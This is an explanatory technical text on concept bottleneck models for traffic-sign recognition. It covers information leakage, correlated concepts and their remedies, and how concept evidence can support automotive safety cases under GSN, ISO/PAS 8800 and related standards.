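Continuous outputs help the nearest-centroid method because they preserve the model's uncertainty. Suppose the output for "6" is 0.45, the output for "8" is 0.1, and the model clearly detects the 0. After rounding, only the 0 remains, and the description is equally close to all six two-digit limits. The continuous values are still closest to "60".

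Heidemann and colleagues tested whether they could improve weak networks individually by retraining four of them with additional African, Arabic and Belgian signs. Each extra dataset only has to contain the one concept, whereas an ordinary classifier would need a combined dataset with matching classes. The four networks' balanced accuracy rose by 1.9 to 4.7 points, although only the gain for the "attention" symbol exceeded the standard deviation between training runs. Accuracy in predicting the class rose from 97.66% to 97.83%, which is about 21 more test images classified correctly.

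### When an output carries more than its name

A continuous output can also carry information unrelated to its concept, which researchers call leakage. Suppose that after joint training, the output for "red border" is 0.91 for "20" signs, 0.92 for "30" signs, and so on up to 0.98 for "120" signs. Every value is above 0.5, so the concept accuracy is perfect, but $f$ can determine the speed limit from the second decimal place without using the digits.

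*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines leakage about the task with mutual information $I$, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Leakage occurs when the predicted concept $\hat C_i$ reveals more about the class $Y$ than the true concept $C_i$ does:

$$I(\hat C_i;Y)>I(C_i;Y)$$

All eight speed limits have a red border, so the true label gives no information about which limit a sign shows. If the limits are equally common, the outputs in the example give $\log_2 8=3$ bits, enough to identify the limit.

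Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, looked for leakage by shrinking the bottleneck to one concept. They used the knee X-rays and compared each model with an "oracle" that derives the grade from the true value of the same concept. These are the typical errors, with the middle column averaged over the ten concepts:

| Model | One concept | All ten concepts |
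|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Oracle | 0.69 | 0.16 |

The joint model trained with one concept did far better than the oracle and nearly as well as the joint model trained with all ten. Its single output must have carried information about the grade that the concept does not contain. Margeloiu and colleagues conclude that independent training may be the only scheme that works as intended.

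Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that sequential training leaks too, even though $g$ never receives the classes. They removed all 4s and 5s from a set of handwritten digits and trained a concept predictor for "is a 4" and "is a 5", so the right answer was always "no". They then trained $f$ to determine from these two outputs whether the digit was odd or even. Because the true labels are the same for every image, $f$ should have scored 50%, but it scored 69%.

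This leakage occurs because a network's confidence depends on how close an image is to its decision boundary. A detector for the digit 3 might output 0.2 for an 8 and 0.01 for a 1. Both values mean "no", but the difference between them distinguishes the 8 from the 1. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even randomly defined concepts leaked information, and that leakage increased with the number of such concepts.

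Leakage also increases when the list of concepts is incomplete. In another experiment, the class depended on whether at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the model had concepts for only two of them. A classifier given only the true labels for those two can reach an AUC of at most 0.875, because the third number decides the class whenever the other two have different signs. The joint model reached 0.999 by passing information about the third number through the outputs for the other two. A sign classifier without a concept for "three digits" might likewise pass that information through its other concepts.

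Leakage makes explanations misleading and corrections unreliable. If an engineer changes the output for "red border" from 0.92 to 1, the correction erases the hidden code for "30". Koh and colleagues found a related effect on the X-rays. When joint training gave the concepts little weight, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that test accuracy does not reveal the problem. It proposes training one linear classifier on the true concepts and another on the predicted ones, then measuring how much better the second predicts the class. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025), Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues propose a measure based on information theory, which they tested mainly on synthetic data.

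A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports leakage about the task of 0.052 for a standard bottleneck model and 0.002 for a design called ECBM. ECBM scored so low because it predicts the class from the image instead of from its concepts, so an engineer who chose it for its low leakage would get a model without a working concept bottleneck.

### Concepts predicted from their companions

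If two concepts usually occur together, $g$ may learn one of them and use it to predict the other, which can also make an output wrong, regardless of $f$. Heidemann and colleagues studied this in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, using the digits 1 and 2 in GTSRB. These have a correlation of 0.64 because both appear on "120" signs.

The researchers edited photographs to remove one digit at a time. Removing the 1 hardly changed the output for either digit, while removing the 2 changed both, so the network seemed to rely on the 2. But on signs with only one of the two digits, it was the accuracy for the 2 that dropped. Heidemann and colleagues suspect that other features are involved. One candidate is the width of the digits, since erasing the 1 from "120" leaves a 2 and a 0 that are narrower than on a real "20" sign.

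GTSRB can seldom be used to detect such confusion. The 43 concepts form 903 pairs, and only 18 of those pairs had enough test images to compare accuracy when the two concepts occur together with accuracy when they occur apart.

The researchers therefore generated pictures of three-dimensional shapes, in which they could control the correlations. Each picture showed two to four shapes out of six. They trained networks on pictures in which two of the shapes always appeared together, then tested them on pictures without this correlation:

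| Shapes always together in training | Accuracy for the first | Accuracy for the second |
|---|---|---|
| Torus and icosphere | 99.5% | 43.1% |
| Cube and cone | 45.1% | 99.8% |
| Cube and sphere | 66.1% | 78.4% |

An icosphere is a ball made of flat triangles. In the first two pairs, the networks learned the distinctive shape and ignored the other. In the third, they learned each shape only partly. Even a weaker correlation of 0.89, combined with half the training data, harmed the detection of icospheres. An ordinary test set with the same correlation did not reveal this, but removing the icosphere from the pictures did.

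The errors spread to other concepts. When cubes always appeared with cones, accuracy for cylinders fell to 80.7%, although cylinders were not correlated with either shape. Training a separate network for each concept raised cylinder accuracy by 18.3 points, which supports the modular design. But separate networks did not repair the correlated concept itself, and accuracy for cubes stayed at 45%.

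Giving more weight to training images that show only one of the two shapes worked better. It raised the accuracy for the icosphere from 93.4% to 97.0% at a correlation of 0.88, and from 71.9% to 80.6% at a correlation of 0.94. But the method can't be used for "octagonal" and "STOP" in GTSRB, because no image there has only one of these two concepts.

The bird concepts have the same weakness as the GTSRB ones. Koh and colleagues replaced noisy attribute labels with the majority label for each species, so a network could predict "black wings" by recognising a crow. Margeloiu and colleagues found that heatmaps for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird and those for "leg colour" missed the legs, even with independent training. They admit that heatmaps may be unsuited to this test.

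*Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) argues, based on images of playing cards and chest X-rays, that bottleneck models can learn the right parts of an image if the labels are accurate and the concepts do not always occur together. If so, the data cause much of the problem, and better data could solve it.

### What the remedies repair

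Rounding limits each output to one bit, so the decimal places can't carry extra information. Costa de Araujo and colleagues overstate the effect when they say that their rounding avoids leakage, because their label predictor learned from $g$'s rounded predictions and could still learn which errors are typical of which class. Mahinpei and colleagues also found that even a modest number of random yes/no concepts can carry more information than one would expect. In the GTSRB experiment, however, the damage was small, because error patterns can only have helped on the 57 images with a wrong concept and a correct class.

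Independent training closes this gap because $f$ is trained only on true labels, without $g$'s errors. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) also states that this scheme keeps the concepts closest to their human meaning, but that it tends to perform worse because $f$ learns from perfect labels and then has to work with noisy predictions. The nearest-centroid method avoids training $f$ at all, and it was the most accurate method Heidemann and colleagues tried on traffic signs.

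Newer designs try to limit leakage without rounding. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) trains each internal representation to be predictable from its own concept, which discourages it from carrying other information. A "30" sign and an "80" sign that both have a red border should then have the same "red border" representation.

*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to extract concepts from a trained network and a multimodal language model to label them. It reports better accuracy than earlier designs, but also that bottleneck models trained on random words still score far above chance. According to the paper, there is no systematic way to tell whether any bottleneck model has learned its concepts as intended or through spurious correlations, because the concept predictor remains a black box.

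None of these restrictions on information solves the correlation problem, because an output that is exactly 0 or 1 can still respond to something that often appears with its concept. *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) makes the general point that training only on concept labels does not prevent this confusion when the concepts are strongly correlated.

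Training on images that break the correlations addresses the problem more directly. Dankworth and colleagues generated 7,227 images that freely combine shapes, colours and symbols on random backgrounds. One combination is a blue, diamond-shaped stop sign. A concept predictor trained on such images could not use the lettering to predict the shape. It might still fail on real photographs, so an engineer would have to test it on both kinds of image.

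In a bottleneck model with rounded outputs and a fixed label predictor, the engineer can state exactly how the output called "octagonal" affects the class, which is hard to do for an ordinary network. Whether that output responds to octagons is as uncertain as it is for a direction found by a probe, and the same checks apply. Separating the shape from confounds such as the word STOP is easier here, because the engineer can show the model a round sign with that word and read the output directly. If "octagonal" stays at 1, the output has the wrong name, even if the model classifies real stop signs accurately.

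## Concept evidence in a safety case

A carmaker that wants to sell a car with an automatic sign reader has to present a safety case for it. Engineers use the wider term "assurance case" when the argument also covers other properties, such as security. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) defines an assurance case as structured and auditable, so someone outside the project should be able to trace every claim to its evidence. A generated picture of a 3 or an accurate probe for "triangular" can serve as evidence, but the engineer has to state which claim it supports.

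### Goals, strategies and evidence

Many engineers draw safety cases as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). A goal is a claim. A strategy explains how a goal divides into smaller goals, and each branch ends in a piece of evidence, which GSN calls a solution. Further boxes record the context in which a claim applies and the assumptions behind it. A small part of a safety case for speed limits might contain these boxes:

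| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal | The classifier tells a limit of 30 from a limit of 80 |
| Context | German roads in daylight, with one type of camera |
| Assumption | A person with normal sight could read the sign |
| Strategy | Argue separately about test performance and about the features that the classifier uses |
| Goal, with its evidence | It confuses fewer than 1 in 1,000 of these signs (results on test images) |
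| Goal, with its evidence | The digits determine its choice (results on edited photographs) |

The notation displays the argument but does not check it, so a reviewer has to judge each link. An engineer could attach a probe's accuracy to the last goal, and the diagram would look just as complete, even though the classifier may ignore a digit that a probe can decode.

Safety cases include concepts because of the semantic gap, a term Costa de Araujo and colleagues use for two problems. The first is the gap between what people intend and what they write down, which a list of concepts narrows. The second is the gap between the written specification and what the network learns from the images. A list does not narrow this second gap by itself, so the engineer also needs to check the trained network.

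A network can pass such a check even if there is a gap between intention and specification. For example, it could match the original GTSRB concept list perfectly and still ignore which way a triangle points, because the list had only one concept for triangles.

### Correct concepts as a goal of their own

Schwalbe and Schels proposed a GSN template for neural networks in 2020. Its top goal is that the system is acceptably safe to operate. The template separates the argument about the development process from the argument about the product. The product argument covers every hazard and every network fault that could cause it. The developer has to show that systematic faults, meaning those built into the network, are improbable, and that the system prevents, detects or mitigates those that remain.

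The claim that systematic faults are improbable then rests on three goals:

| Goal | Type of failure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The network performs safely on a representative test set | Poor generalisation from unrepresentative training data | Tests on systematically collected cases |
| The network is robust | A small change to the input changes the output | Arguments for each relevant kind of change |
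| The network uses correct concepts and relations | Wrong internal representation or logic | Visualization, concept analysis, rule extraction, formal verification |

The goal about concepts is that the network uses the essential concepts and reasons sensibly with them. Feature visualization, heatmaps and concept analysis support the first part. For the second, engineers can extract rules from the network and ask experts to judge them, or verify that the network follows rules the experts wrote in advance.

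Schwalbe and Schels added this goal because they considered the space of possible images too complex for tests alone. They used "correct" to mean beneficial or necessary for the task, as judged by experts. Their example was a speed limit classifier, which has to detect and distinguish digits. They regarded visualization and heatmaps as qualitative and wanted concept analysis to supply numbers.

Those numbers only partly support the goal. The goal is that the network *uses* the essential concepts, whereas the quality of a concept embedding measures whether a probe can find them. Their digit experiment is evidence about whether the concepts can be found. Schwalbe and Schels also mention the slope of the class output along the embedding, which comes closer to measuring use but describes only the effect of tiny changes. To support the goal as they word it, an engineer would need to remove the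 concept or edit photographs.

The template also allows for enforcement, in which engineers retrain the network until its concept outputs obey the rules. This may well improve the network, but a good score on the same check is then weaker evidence, because the engineers trained the network to score well on it. They need a different check, or at least images not used in the retraining.

Schwalbe (2022), in *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods*, kept the three types of failure and reviewed the methods that can provide evidence about each. She sorted the methods by their place in the network's life cycle and by whether they improve the network, prove a property or reduce a risk. She found a particular need for quantitative methods to verify requirements that experts state in terms of concepts. She developed several such methods, and concluded that more gaps must be filled to make a safety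 argument convincing.

### A recall requirement for each concept

Costa de Araujo and colleagues argued more specifically in 2024 that the critical measure for their classifier is recall, the share of actual roadwork signs that it recognises. If the classifier misses a sign, the system does not ask the driver to take over at the construction site.

They adopted a general argument structure by Simon Burton and Benjamin Herd. Its top goal is that the machine learning system satisfies the safety requirements allocated to it in a defined context. The sub-goals follow the system's life cycle: specification, data, design, demonstrated performance and operation. The developer has to find, reduce or mitigate the insufficiencies in each. Concepts do not have a goal of their own here, unlike in the 2020 template. They support four of the five sub-goals:

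| Sub-goal | Contribution of the concepts |
|---|---|
| Specification | A fuller description of each class |
| Design | An intermediate layer that people can inspect |
| Performance | Additional requirements that engineers can test |
| Operation | Rules that flag implausible outputs |

The performance argument starts from the requirement that the classifier detects roadwork signs. For an ordinary network, this becomes a minimum recall and a minimum precision (the share of "roadwork" predictions that are correct). The bottleneck model allows four more requirements. On images of roadwork signs, recall for each of the concepts "white", "red border", "triangular" and "construction site" must reach a threshold $\theta$.

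Costa de Araujo and colleagues leave the value of $\theta$ open, and it does not follow directly from the number of signs that the system may miss. Suppose the classifier needs all four concepts and each has a recall of 99%. It misses 1% of the signs if the errors all fall on the same images, and 4% if they all fall on different images. To guarantee a class recall of 99% regardless of overlap, each concept would need a recall of 99.75%. The label predictor sometimes recovers from a wrong concept, so engineers still have to measure the class recall. The concept requirements help them locate errors but cannot replace the requirement for the class.

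A model can also easily pass three of the four requirements for the wrong reason. Every roadwork sign is white and triangular with a red border, so a model that outputs these three concepts for every image has perfect recall for them. Costa de Araujo and colleagues point out that engineers can also apply every class requirement to the concepts. Such a model would fail a minimum precision requirement for "triangular" measured over all classes.

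The bottleneck model did about two percentage points worse on average than the ordinary network on roadwork signs. A developer who chooses it accepts more missed signs in return for errors that are easier to understand. This trade is reasonable if understanding the errors leads to repairs that more than make up for the difference, or if the ordinary network's advantage disappears on unfamiliar roads. Costa de Araujo and colleagues believe that careful tuning can narrow the gap, but they did not test whether the bottleneck model holds up better outside GTSRB.

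The paper lists correlated concepts among the threats to its conclusions and says the method relies on the model learning the concepts properly. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), that reliance would be an assumption, and much of the argument depends on it. A reviewer should ask for a separate goal instead of this assumption, such as "the output called 'construction site' responds to the symbol and not to the class". Signs that combine the symbol with an unusual shape or colour could provide evidence for that goal.

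Both structures are research proposals. Costa de Araujo and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, they are the first to use concept-based models to strengthen a safety argument. Neither team reports that an assessor approved a vehicle on this basis.

### What the standards require

The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which concerns hazards from malfunctions such as a software bug or a broken chip. Developers have to argue that their system is functionally safe. Schwalbe and Schels consider the standard's recommended methods insufficient for neural networks because the standard does not cover faults specific to these networks.

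ISO 21448, from 2022, covers hazards that arise when every part works as built but the function itself is inadequate. A classifier that relies on motion blur would be such a case. According to Costa de Araujo and colleagues, a sufficient argument under the standard shows that inadequate outputs of the machine learning component will not lead to hazardous behaviour.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends both standards to AI. It is a publicly available specification, which has a lower status than a full International Standard. According to its introduction, applications vary too widely and the technology changes too fast for detailed requirements on how to reach an acceptably low risk. It instead gives principles for each project to use in writing its own assurance argument. It focuses mainly on machine learning, but ISO states that it does not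 cover specific methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail.

The closest material to concept evidence is in an annex on architectural and development measures. In ISO's August 2024 draft, that annex has the headings "Verifying feature selection", "Attention or saliency maps" and "Interpretable latent features". Concept embeddings would fit naturally under the last heading, since "latent space" is another name for activation space. The published edition's annex on these measures is informative, meaning that it offers guidance but imposes no requirements.

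AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method, not a standard. Costa de Araujo and colleagues describe six stages, in which developers define the scope, derive safety requirements for the machine learning component, specify the data, train the model, verify it on unseen data and deploy it. They repeat the process when they discover new insufficiencies. A developer who writes a safety requirement for "construction site" therefore has to test that requirement during verification.

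| Document | What the developer has to argue | Role of concept evidence |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | The system is functionally safe | No specific role |
| ISO 21448 | Inadequate outputs do not lead to hazards | Can help explain inadequate outputs |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | The AI system meets its safety requirements with sufficient confidence | The developer's choice, with related measures in an informative annex |
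| AMLAS | The component meets the safety requirements derived for it | Needed if the developer sets requirements for concepts |

These documents therefore allow a developer to offer concept evidence, but none appears to require it. Whether an assessor accepts it depends on the supporting argument. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) lists data quality, robustness and performance under diverse conditions as examples of the new evidence that machine learning needs, but does not list internal concepts. An ISO/IEC specification on explainability (2025), which is not specific to cars, discusses the role of explainability in verification and validation.

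The rules for cars are also about to change, so a carmaker that starts a safety case now may have to defend it under different ones. ISO/PAS 8800 remains in force as published, but ISO marked it for revision on 10 February 2026. By mid-March ISO had abandoned a plan to replace it with a two-part specification of the same kind. A full International Standard, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*, is also planned, and on 3 March it was a preliminary project at the first stage of ISO's process.

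### From the right concepts to fewer hazardous errors

Since the standards leave the argument to the developer, the developer has to state why concept evidence bears on safety at all. The reasoning needs four premises:

1. The listed concepts are necessary and sufficient for the task.
2. The check identifies these concepts in the network.
3. The classifier's output depends on them.
4. All of this holds throughout the operating conditions.

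The developer then concludes that hazardous errors are less likely.

The premise that the check identifies the concepts fails when a probe has learned a feature that tends to appear with its concept instead of the concept itself. Probes trained without any examples of their concept still reached 74% accuracy. The premise that the classifier depends on the concepts fails when it does not use what a probe can decode, which may have happened in the networks that could not classify signs without a telltale patch.

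The absence of a concept is a reason for concern only if the classifier needs that concept. The accurate greyscale network from the GTSRB competition would fail any check for "red", but that failure would not be evidence about its safety. Digits are a better concept to check for in a classifier of speed limit signs.

To check that the concepts are sufficient, an engineer can first confirm that no two classes have the same description. But this check covers only the 43 classes on the list, and concepts that are sufficient for naming a sign can still be insufficient for choosing a speed. For example, a round sticker on the back of a lorry might show an 80 inside a red ring. The sticker has every concept of the "80" sign, but it does not set the limit for the road. A real "80" sign may also have a plate below it that restricts the limit to wet roads.

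Whether a distinction matters also depends on how the car uses the classifier's output. After Heidemann and colleagues split the triangle concept, the classes "pedestrians" and "children crossing" still differed in only one concept. The researchers thought confusing the two would probably not endanger anyone, but left the final judgement to whoever designs the rest of the system. A car that slows down more for children than for adults would need to tell them apart.

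Schwalbe and Schels suggest that engineers find the relevant concepts by taking those that a program needs to draw artificial images of the scene, or those that networks for similar tasks use. A drawing program is a reasonable source, but it covers only the concepts its designers thought of. Copying from other networks is risky because a shortcut that several networks share would look like a relevant concept. An expert still has to decide whether each candidate belongs to the task.

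**The right concepts in fog.** Suppose now that a classifier passes every check on clear photographs. Probes find the ring and the digits, and replacing the 3 with an 8 changes the answer from "30" to "80". Fog lowers the contrast $c$ of a sign with distance $d$, approximately as

$$c=e^{-3d/V}$$

where $V$ is the visibility, the distance at which about 5% of the contrast is left. Let the ring detector compute $\max(0,10c-2)$ and the detector for the 3 compute $\max(0,10c-4)$. The digit needs more contrast because its strokes are thinner, and the detector for the 0 behaves in the same way. With a visibility of 100 metres, the results are as follows:

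| Situation | Contrast | Ring | Digit 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 1.00 | 8.0 | 6.0 | "30" |
| Fog, 20 metres away | 0.55 | 3.5 | 1.5 | "30" |
| Fog, 40 metres away | 0.30 | 1.0 | 0 | "no vehicles" |

At 40 metres, the classifier detects a blank round white sign with a red border. This is what a "no vehicles" sign looks like, so the car might brake as if the road were closed, while the drivers behind it can barely see. The classifier has not learned a shortcut. It relies on the ring and the digits, as it should, and fails because the digits disappear before the ring does. The runtime rules of Costa de Araujo and colleagues would not catch the error either, since one colour, one shape, one border colour and no number form a valid description.

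An engineer therefore has to repeat the checks across the operational design domain, the set of conditions the system is designed for. Five kinds of weather, four kinds of light, three distances and three levels of dirt make 180 combinations. With 200 images for each, the engineer needs 36,000 images, about 70% as many as GTSRB contains. GTSRB also has no images taken at night.

These images would also show directly how often the classifier is wrong in each condition, but one reason to still check the concepts is that they can reveal a shrinking margin before any error occurs. In the table, the classifier is right at 20 metres and an ordinary test records a success, but the activation for the 3 has already fallen from 6 to 1.5. To deal with the fog itself, the system needs another safeguard, such as a visibility sensor that signals when the sign reader is no longer reliable.

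**Fewer errors than what?** Even if all four premises hold, a classifier that uses the right concepts can make more errors than one with a shortcut. Suppose that a digit-based classifier misreads 1% of signs on every road. A second classifier relies on a companion feature, which misleads it on 0.5% of the signs on familiar roads and on half of those on unfamiliar roads. If $q$ is the share of signs on unfamiliar roads, its error rate is

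$$0.005\,(1-q)+0.5\,q$$

The classifier that relies on the shortcut is the better choice if the car drives only on familiar roads. The two classifiers are about equal when 1% of the signs are on unfamiliar roads, and at 5% the shortcut classifier makes three times as many errors as the other. Concept evidence is most valuable when the test set does not represent the roads the car will drive on, which is also when the premise about operating conditions is hardest to establish.

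The conclusion also concerns *hazardous* errors, which a concept check does not distinguish from harmless ones. Under ISO/PAS 8800, hazard analysis is part of engineering the whole vehicle and is outside the document's scope. The safety case has to use the results of that vehicle-level analysis to establish, for example, that missing a roadwork sign is worse than confusing two warning signs.

### How much a pass or a failure changes

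Suppose that an engineer considers it equally likely that a classifier is sound or relies on a shortcut. Suppose also that sound classifiers pass a concept check 90% of the time, and classifiers with a shortcut pass it 60% of the time, because the shortcut usually accompanies the concept in the test images. All of these figures are invented. Out of 1,000 such classifiers, one would expect:

| | Pass | Fail |
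|---|---|---|
| Sound | 450 | 50 |
| Shortcut | 300 | 200 |
| Share that is sound | 60% | 20% |

A pass raises the probability that the classifier is sound from 0.5 to 0.6, and a failure lowers it to 0.2. The pass multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, while the failure divides them by 0.4/0.1 = 4. If sound classifiers pass more often than unsound ones, a failure shifts the odds more than a pass whenever the two pass rates add up to more than 1, as they usually do for checks that most classifiers pass.

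Better test images make the check more informative. If the engineer adds signs that show the concept without its companion feature, or the feature without the concept, perhaps only 10% of the classifiers with a shortcut still pass. A pass then raises the probability that the classifier has learned the concept to 0.9, and a failure lowers it to 0.1. Spending the same effort on repeating the weak check helps much less. A second pass would raise the probability from 0.6 to 0.69 if it were independent of the first, and hardly at all if it used similar photographs with the same companion feature.

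Reporting only the best of several checks can remove most of a pass's value as evidence. Suppose the developer tries three independent versions of the weak check and reports only the best result. A sound classifier passes with a probability of $1-0.1^3=0.999$, and one with a shortcut passes with a probability of $1-0.4^3=0.936$. After a reported pass, the probability that the classifier is sound is just under 0.52. A safety case should therefore record how many checks the developer ran, including those that failed.

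Failing a concept test is informative only if sound classifiers rarely fail it. A badly trained probe can miss a concept that the network represents well. If sound classifiers failed as often as unsound ones, a failure would leave the probability that the classifier is sound at its starting value of 0.5. The engineer should rule out a fault in the probe before blaming the classifier.

### Finding faults with concept evidence

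This asymmetry suggests using concept checks to look for faults, since they don't have to prove anything in that role. The best bottleneck model missed a roadwork sign. An ordinary classifier would have reported only "yield", but the bottleneck model's outputs also pointed to the construction symbol, so an engineer could look for more photographs in which that symbol is hard to see. If the diagnosis is wrong, the engineer will have wasted some work, but the next test will show that the error is still there.

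Concepts also make requirements easier to trace. If a requirement names the construction symbol, an engineer can link that requirement to the training images that contain the symbol, the test results for it and the rules that use it during operation. A reviewer can then ask specific questions, such as how many of the images show the symbol in the dark. A reviewer could ask some of these questions using only the class label "roadwork", but that label does not separate a lack of dark images from a lack of legible symbols. Costa de Araujo and colleagues expect concept labels to make it easier to analyse how well a dataset covers the possible inputs.

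Concepts also help engineers decide which images to examine. Ranking errors by the number of wrong concepts finds unusual images quickly, but it puts the missed roadwork sign near the bottom of the list. Engineers can correct this by giving more weight to concepts that distinguish dangerous confusions from harmless ones.

These uses fit both GSN structures. In the 2020 template, diagnosis helps reduce the number of systematic faults. In the 2024 argument, it informs the next round of specification, data collection and training. In both cases, tests on new images provide the evidence that the repair worked.

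### False confidence, failure rates and retraining

Readers of a safety case can give concept evidence too much weight. In a GSN diagram, a passed check gets the same kind of box as any other evidence, even if it only raised the probability of the claim it supports from 0.5 to 0.6. People tend to find a named concept or a clear picture convincing, but participants in one study were most confident about the features they located least accurately. A developer can also manipulate a network so that its visualizations show whatever an auditor hopes to find. A safety case can reduce these problems by stating, next to each result, what the check would have shown if the classifier had relied on a likely shortcut.

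Concept evidence also doesn't provide a failure rate. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that someone has already broken down the acceptable risk for the vehicle into target metrics and error rates for the AI component. The paper argues that this has not been done for Level 3 systems, which drive the car themselves under certain conditions and ask the driver to take over when necessary. Even where a target exists, evidence that the classifier uses the digits does not show that it meets the target.

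Tests can show this, but they need many images. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 10,000 signs lead to an error, an engineer needs the network to classify about 30,000 independent images without a mistake. GTSRB contains 30 frames of each physical sign, and these are far from independent. There is no obvious way to calculate how many fewer images the engineer would need after a successful concept check. The calculation would require real values in place of the invented pass rates of 90% and 60%. Researchers could measure these on networks trained with and without a planted shortcut, but the results might not apply to shortcuts that nobody planted.

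Defenders of concept evidence can reply that a safety case contains more than error rates. ISO/PAS 8800 has a clause on the role of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments, and a low error rate on a test set is convincing only if the test set represents real driving conditions. Concept evidence can support or challenge the assumption that it does. That is a reason to present concept evidence alongside the test results, as Schwalbe and Schels do, but it would be a poor reason to accept fewer tests.

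Old probes may stop working after the classifier is retrained, and even a small update can introduce a new shortcut if the additional photographs contain one. ISO/PAS 8800 has clauses on retraining and renewed approval, and on periodically re-evaluating the assurance argument while the cars are in use. A developer who relies on concept evidence has to include it in each renewed approval and re-evaluation.

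Much of that work is automatic. The engineer can reuse the labelled images and the edited photographs, and training a linear probe takes little time. Testing 43 concepts with 30 probes in each of three layers requires 3,870 probes, which a computer can train unattended. People still have to inspect the pictures and attribution maps and look for confounds in the new training data.

The modular design of Heidemann and colleagues reduces this effort. After an engineer retrains the detector for one symbol, the evidence about how the other networks detect their concepts remains valid, but the evidence about the class does not, because the changed detector may respond to signs it used to ignore. For example, if it begins to detect a construction symbol on dirty yield signs, the classifier could mistake them for roadwork signs, since the other detectors' outputs also nearly fit "roadwork". The car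 would then hand control to the driver unnecessarily, and only a new test of the whole classifier would show how often this happens.
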